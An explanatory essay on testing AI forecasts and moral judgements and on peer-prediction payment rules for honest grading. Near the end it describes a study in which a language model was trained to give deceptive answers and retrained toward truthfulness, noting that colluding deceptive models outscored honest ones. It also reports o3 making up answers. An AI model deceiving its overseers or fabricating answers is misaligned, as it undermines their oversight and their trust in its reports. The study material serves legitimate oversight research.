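Some questions cannot be checked now but can be later. Carlsmith suggests that people who want to evaluate long-range forecasts could collect and grade shorter-range ones, or ones made long ago.

However, a method's record over short periods can be misleading about its accuracy over long ones. Suppose a country has a 2% chance of a revolution each year. A forecaster who always predicts no revolution is right 98% of the time about the next year, but has only a 22% chance of being right about the next 75 years. Testers can partly address this by scoring each method at one, five and twenty years to see how quickly its accuracy declines.

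History could provide tests over longer periods. Shulman imagines giving an AI system only the data available in 1900 and asking it to forecast quantum mechanics or modern AI. He points out that AI systems are usually trained on text about later events, so they may remember the answer instead of working it out. He adds that history offers few independent cases. If developers correct a system's forecast about quantum mechanics, they also give it a hint about nuclear weapons, so its next forecast is no longer a fresh test. Questions about people's love lives would supply millions of largely independent cases, but success on those may not carry over to questions about whole societies.

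When there are few test cases, a useless method can score well by luck. Suppose testers try 1,000 constitutions on 20 yes-or-no questions from history, and all the answers are guesses. There is still about a 72% chance that at least one constitution gets 17 or more right. The testers should try the highest-scoring constitution on new cases before trusting it, but there may not be enough new cases in history.

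Moral history could also supply test cases. A tester could give a system only texts written before 1750 and see whether it concludes that slavery is wrong. Carlsmith warns that we can learn how moral opinion changes without learning whether the new consensus is right. We are rightly confident that slavery is wrong, so the test would be worth running. But its answer key would be our own moral convictions, and we have no such key for questions on which we still disagree.

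### Agreement between methods

Agreement between two methods on moral questions can raise the chance that their accuracy on checkable questions carries over to ethics, which their checkable record cannot do. Suppose that chance starts at 50%, and each method is right 90% of the time on checkable yes-or-no questions, with independent errors. If their accuracy carries over, they should agree on 82% of moral questions. If both are guessing independently, they should agree on half. Agreement on eight moral questions out of ten would raise the chance to about 87%.

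As with the ladder's graders, this works only if the methods don't share their mistakes. If they do, they might agree just as often when their records don't carry over as when they do, so their agreement would leave the chance at 50%.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining the views of the systems with the best constitutions. But choosing them all by the same tests probably makes them more alike, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Shulman describes a better arrangement for factual disputes, in which people with opposing politics each train a system to predict events accurately. He compares this with scientists of different religions, who all accept that dinosaurs lived millions of years ago. Their agreement is impressive because some of them would have had reason to prefer another answer. Moral philosophers, however, have no evidence comparable to the fossils those scientists can examine.

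A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* proposed building increasingly good models of philosophical reasoning and comparing them with one another and with human reasoning held out of training. The models could give different answers, as long as each judged the others' answers acceptable and not disastrous. Wei Dai replied that all the models might fail on a class of problems that nobody has thought of yet, so nobody would know to test for it.

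### Whether checkable training helps with open-ended work

Developers already train AI systems heavily on mathematics and programming, so they could find out whether this training makes the systems better at philosophy. The blog post *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* argues that it may make them worse.

Training models on right answers may discourage them from admitting ignorance. If "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score. According to the post, OpenAI's o3 made up answers to 33% of a set of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. A model that guesses like this might also present an open moral question as settled.

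This seems to be a problem with the scoring more than with checkable questions. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who has no idea whether an event will happen expects a penalty of 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.41 for saying 90%. Anyone who tries Shulman's plan should use a score of this kind, because otherwise the systems that win may be the boldest guessers.

The other main worry is that the training narrows a model's range of ideas. In some experiments on mathematics and code, trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had many. Other researchers dispute this and report that longer training expands the set of problems a model can solve. The post also acknowledges that the same training teaches models to keep a long argument coherent and check its steps, which philosophers also need to do.

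There is little direct evidence on whether training on checkable tasks carries over to questions that can't be checked. The post's author doesn't know of any study that compares the same model's philosophical ability at different stages of training. The "thinking" mode barely helped the judge models that Cooper and colleagues tested. Newer models did better, but they differ from older ones in many ways besides their training on checkable tasks, so their improvement doesn't show that the training carried over.

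The post suggests comparing the base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of openly available models. Testers could, for example, ask why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent and see whether the model notices that he did not prove this. Because this question has a known answer, it could show whether mathematical training makes models more likely to accept a false premise. Testers could also ask which moral theory is correct and have philosophers grade how the model weighs the alternatives and tracks its uncertainty. The result of that test would depend on how far we trust the philosophers' grades.

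## Paying for honest effort by comparing independent reports

Philosophers who grade AI systems' essays might skim them, or give the marks they think others expect. The organiser can't easily tell, because nobody knows the right marks and signs of effort are easy to imitate. For this kind of problem, economists and computer scientists have designed payment rules, called peer prediction, that need no answer key. The rules compare several people's independent reports, so that each person earns most by working carefully and reporting honestly.

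### Why paying for agreement isn't enough

The simplest rule would pay two readers whenever they agree. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) explains why this fails. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one. If she earns money by agreeing with the next buyer, she will hide her bad experience.

Their numerical example is about products, but it also works for essays. Suppose half of all essays are sound, and a careful reader approves of 85% of the sound ones and 45% of the unsound ones. Ann reads an essay and disapproves. This lowers the chance that it is sound from 50% to 21%, but another careful reader, Ben, still has a 54% chance of approving. If the organiser pays for agreement, Ann can expect to earn more by saying that she approves.

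Miller and colleagues instead have the organiser turn Ann's report into a forecast of Ben's. The forecast chance that Ben approves is 54% if Ann says she disapproves and 71% if she says she approves. The organiser then scores the forecast against what Ben reports. Since Ann really did disapprove, 54% is the right forecast, so her expected Brier score is better if she is honest (0.249) than if she lies (0.280), as lower is better. The organiser can also scale up the payments until careful reading is worth the effort.

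The organiser has to know how often readers approve of sound and unsound essays, and the readers have to share those beliefs. Honesty is Ann's best choice only if Ben is honest too. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour, but so is approving of every essay. If everyone does that, each reader's Brier score is 0.08, compared with an average of 0.22 when everyone is honest, and nobody has to read anything.

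### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed a method that doesn't require the organiser to know how opinions are distributed. Each person answers a question and predicts how other people will answer it. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

Suppose 40% of readers call an argument sound, but readers typically predicted that 30% would. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. "Sound" earns ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29, while "unsound" earns ln(0.6/0.7), or −0.15. Readers also earn points for predicting the shares accurately. The minority answer scores higher here, so readers have no reason to side with the majority.

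Honest answers earn more because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Someone who finds the argument sound has some reason to expect that others will too. She therefore expects a larger share of people to say "sound" than those who disagree with her expect, so she thinks the average prediction of that share will be too low. Someone who finds the argument unsound can reason the same way about "unsound". This assumes that everyone would have the same beliefs about the distribution of opinions if they didn't know their own opinion.

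*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist. The method heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise invented items, and paying people according to their scores made them more honest.

Researchers later used the same idea to look for correct answers. The Overcoming Bias post *Surprising Popularity* points out that the organisers never need to learn the truth, so they could apply the method even to the morality of abortion. The method might work for facts. For example, many people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg also know that others will get it wrong, so the right answer can be more common than people predict. But a view about abortion might be surprisingly common only because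 the people who hold it rarely say so in public.

### Subtracting the agreement that takes no effort

Prelec's guarantee requires a very large number of people to answer the same question, but an essay may have only two or three readers. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a rule for yes-or-no judgements that works with so few, as long as each person rates several items.

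In the simplest version, Ann gains a point if she and Ben agree about an essay they both rated. She loses a point if her rating of a second essay matches his rating of a third. Since those are different essays, any match comes only from how often each rater says yes. Subtracting these matches leaves the agreement that comes from judging the same essay.

Suppose half the essays are sound, and Ann and Ben each have an 80% chance of judging any essay correctly, making mistakes independently. When they rate the same essay, both are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04, so they agree with probability 0.68. Their ratings of different essays match half the time, so each earns an average of 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

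| What both raters do | Agreement on the same essay | Agreement across different essays | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always say yes | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Guess | 50% | 50% | 0 |

If Ann guesses while Ben reads carefully, she also earns nothing. If careful reading costs her $3 worth of effort per essay, the organiser can make it worthwhile by paying more than about $17 a point. Ann would also earn more by being more skilled: 0.24 points if she judged 90% of the essays correctly and Ben still got 80% right.

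Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest rating is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. This holds even if raters differ in ability or use different strategies for different items. The organiser doesn't need to know how many essays are sound or how good the raters are. But the proof assumes that raters don't know whom they are being compared with, and that someone who makes no effort is right only half the time.

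### When raters share a cheap cue

Lazy raters are more likely to judge an essay by something they can see at a glance, such as how fluent it is, than to rate it at random.

Suppose half the essays are fluent, and fluency has nothing to do with soundness. Ann and Ben skim each essay and say yes if it is fluent. They agree about every shared essay, and their ratings of different essays still match half the time. Each earns the difference, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is nearly three times what they would earn by reading carefully, and they do less work.

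Neither Ann nor Ben can gain by becoming careful alone. If Ann judges soundness while Ben judges fluency, they agree about a shared essay only half the time, and she earns nothing. Both can settle on fluency without conspiring, because it is easy to notice. People who rate intelligence reports could settle on headings in the same way.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that changing the payment formula can't remove this problem in general. Suppose raters can follow a cue that produces exactly the same pattern of agreement as careful judgement but takes less effort. The organiser sees only the reports, so raters earn the same under any rule whether they all follow the cue or all judge carefully. Every rater is therefore better off if they all follow the cue. The result applies to rules, including Dasgupta and Ghosh's, that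 don't require the organiser to know in advance how careful judgements are distributed.

An organiser who knew that careful raters agree 68% of the time would be suspicious of two raters who always agreed. But the organiser wouldn't catch raters who used a cue that also made them agree about 68% of the time, such as a vague impression of how scholarly the essay sounds.

Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which people reported honestly under such rules and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

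### Checking a few of the ratings

Gao and colleagues recommend comparing some ratings with those of a trusted evaluator. If students grade one another's essays, for example, a teaching assistant can grade a random sample. Students who graded an essay in the sample earn a bonus for agreeing with the assistant, and the others receive a flat payment. Careful grading is then a student's best choice whatever the other students do, as long as the assistant checks often enough.

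Suppose the assistant judges 90% of essays correctly, and the organiser uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to compare Ann with the assistant, paying her $100 a point. If Ann reads carefully, they agree on 74% of the essays they share, so she earns an average of $24 when the organiser checks her. If she judges by fluency, she earns nothing on average. Careful reading costs her $3, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a check is more than 3/24, or one in eight.

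Paying for the unchecked essays by peer comparison works worse than paying a flat amount for them. Without a check, two careful raters would earn $18 each, while two who judge by fluency would earn $50 each. Checks then have to outweigh both the effort of reading and the extra money from judging by fluency. Careful reading pays the whole group better only if the organiser checks more than five essays in eight.

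Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly natural conditions, flat payments require no more checks than any general-purpose peer-comparison rule they knew of. They also report that a grading system with spot checks and flat payments worked well in a large class over three years. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as wasteful because an organiser would need so many. They may be right about the cost, but peer comparisons don't reduce it if raters share a cue that takes little effort to observe.

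Spot checks might also work for moral arguments, because they don't require certainty. The trusted evaluator's grades only have to match the grades of careful raters more often than the grades of raters who skim. An experienced philosopher's grades might meet this requirement, although the bonus would then also reward students for sharing that philosopher's taste.

An organiser could also mix in a few arguments with known faults, much as the recognition study mixed in invented brands. The mistaken critique of Aunt Dahlia's first premise would be a good test. If raters can't tell which items are tests, they have a reason to read all of them carefully, but this doesn't help the organiser decide between careful raters who disagree about the man without legs.

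### Forecasting what other forecasters will say

Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed, is a way to pay forecasters when questions may never resolve. The organiser divides people with good track records into two separate teams and pays each person according to how well they predict the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and forecast well, the best way to predict its forecast is to work out the answer.

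Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers could later be checked. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and asked them to forecast ten short-term outcomes, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, and another for prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in an earlier tournament. In the third group, the organisers drew the winners at random.

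| Basis for the prize | Median error (lower is better) | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| The superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| A random draw | −0.34 | 37 minutes |

The errors are standardised so that the random-draw group's average is 0. Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as rewarding accuracy, and both worked better than the random draw. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes people thought possible, rewarding accuracy did slightly better.

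But the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on what actually happened, so people who tried to match them were matching forecasters with a direct reason to be accurate. Nobody could pay a panel that way in time for a question about 2100. The experiment shows that people will work hard to match good forecasters, but it leaves open whether two teams would stay accurate if they only tried to match each other.

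A second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how various policies would change the number. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies very similarly (a correlation of 0.83). Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual number was about 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people died in the first nine months of that year. The pandemic was hard to predict, so paying the forecasters for accuracy might not have helped, but the results show that independent teams can agree closely and still be far off.

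The teams' estimates of each policy's effect are counterfactual, so they are harder to assess. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low ranking of bans on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to the forecasters' ranking of stay-at-home orders as the most effective single policy.

Reciprocal scoring can also reward lazy answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could win by all saying 500 million after careful modelling, but also by all saying 100 million after a quick search, or by all saying zero. If everyone knows that at least one of them will do the work, the others have a reason to do it too.

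A forecaster may also have a reason to ignore information that only she has. If she finds an important article in a language few people read, she may leave it out of her forecast because the other team probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information. If each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. This works less well for a new philosophical argument, which perhaps nobody else will think of. Reciprocal scoring would then discourage the kind of contribution that philosophers most value.

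After the COVID-19 study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs, and estimated the difference at about 15% on average. Even so, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes using the method for long-range scenarios and for judging how insightful people's explanations are. The same weakness would matter more there, since other people are unlikely to predict an unusual insight.

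### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. Models A and B answer the same question, and a third model, which can be much weaker, estimates the probability of B's answer before and after reading A's. If the estimate rises from 10% to 20%, A's answer scores ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.69. A misleading or empty answer should improve the prediction less and so score lower.

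Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then used peer prediction scores to train it to be truthful again. The scores came from a model with 135 million parameters, and the training didn't use the correct answers. The larger model regained most of the accuracy it had lost. Asking a judge model with 7 billion parameters to rate the answers directly worked less well.

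A weak model can be useful here because it can't solve the problem alone and has to rely on the answer it reads. An honest answer therefore helps it much more than a deceptive one. Ordinary judge models did worse than chance at detecting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

However, the method's success varied greatly by subject. Qiu and colleagues compared models' average scores with their accuracy across many subjects. The correlation was 0.50 overall and 0.80 in mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. These questions had answer keys, so the humanities result is little direct evidence of how well the method would judge philosophical arguments, but it is still discouraging because peer prediction is most needed in subjects like the humanities.

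Like Prelec, Qiu and colleagues assume in their main theorem that everyone starts with the same beliefs. Their second theorem relaxes this assumption, but it requires large groups of models with representative beliefs and guarantees only that a model has little to gain by being dishonest. Neither theorem rules out collusion. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model read the answers of four models, and deceptive models scored higher than honest ones when at least two were deceptive. With a smaller model reading the answers, honest models still scored higher when two were deceptive.

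The scores also cover the models' whole reasoning traces, not just their final answers. A developer who used the scores in training would therefore reward the traces, which OpenAI tries to avoid.

### Careful, honest and wrong

These theorems are about whether people report their judgements honestly, not whether those judgements are true. Suppose Ann and Ben each judge only 20% of essays correctly, because each learned a bad theory of argument. If their mistakes are otherwise independent, both are right 4% of the time and both are wrong 64%. They therefore agree 68% of the time and earn 0.18, the same as when each was right 80% of the time.

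Dasgupta and Ghosh exclude this case by assuming that raters who try are right at least half the time. An organiser can test this assumption for ordinary tasks by first giving raters some items with known answers, but would have to accept it untested for moral arguments.

The diligent crank's community could therefore earn high payments under these rules. Suppose two members independently use the number patterns in their old book to make yes-or-no forecasts for 2100, and half of the answers are yes. If both calculate carefully, they will agree on nearly every shared question and earn close to 0.5. A neighbour who guesses will earn nothing. The payments would reward the two members for careful work, even though their forecasts are no better than the neighbour's guesses.
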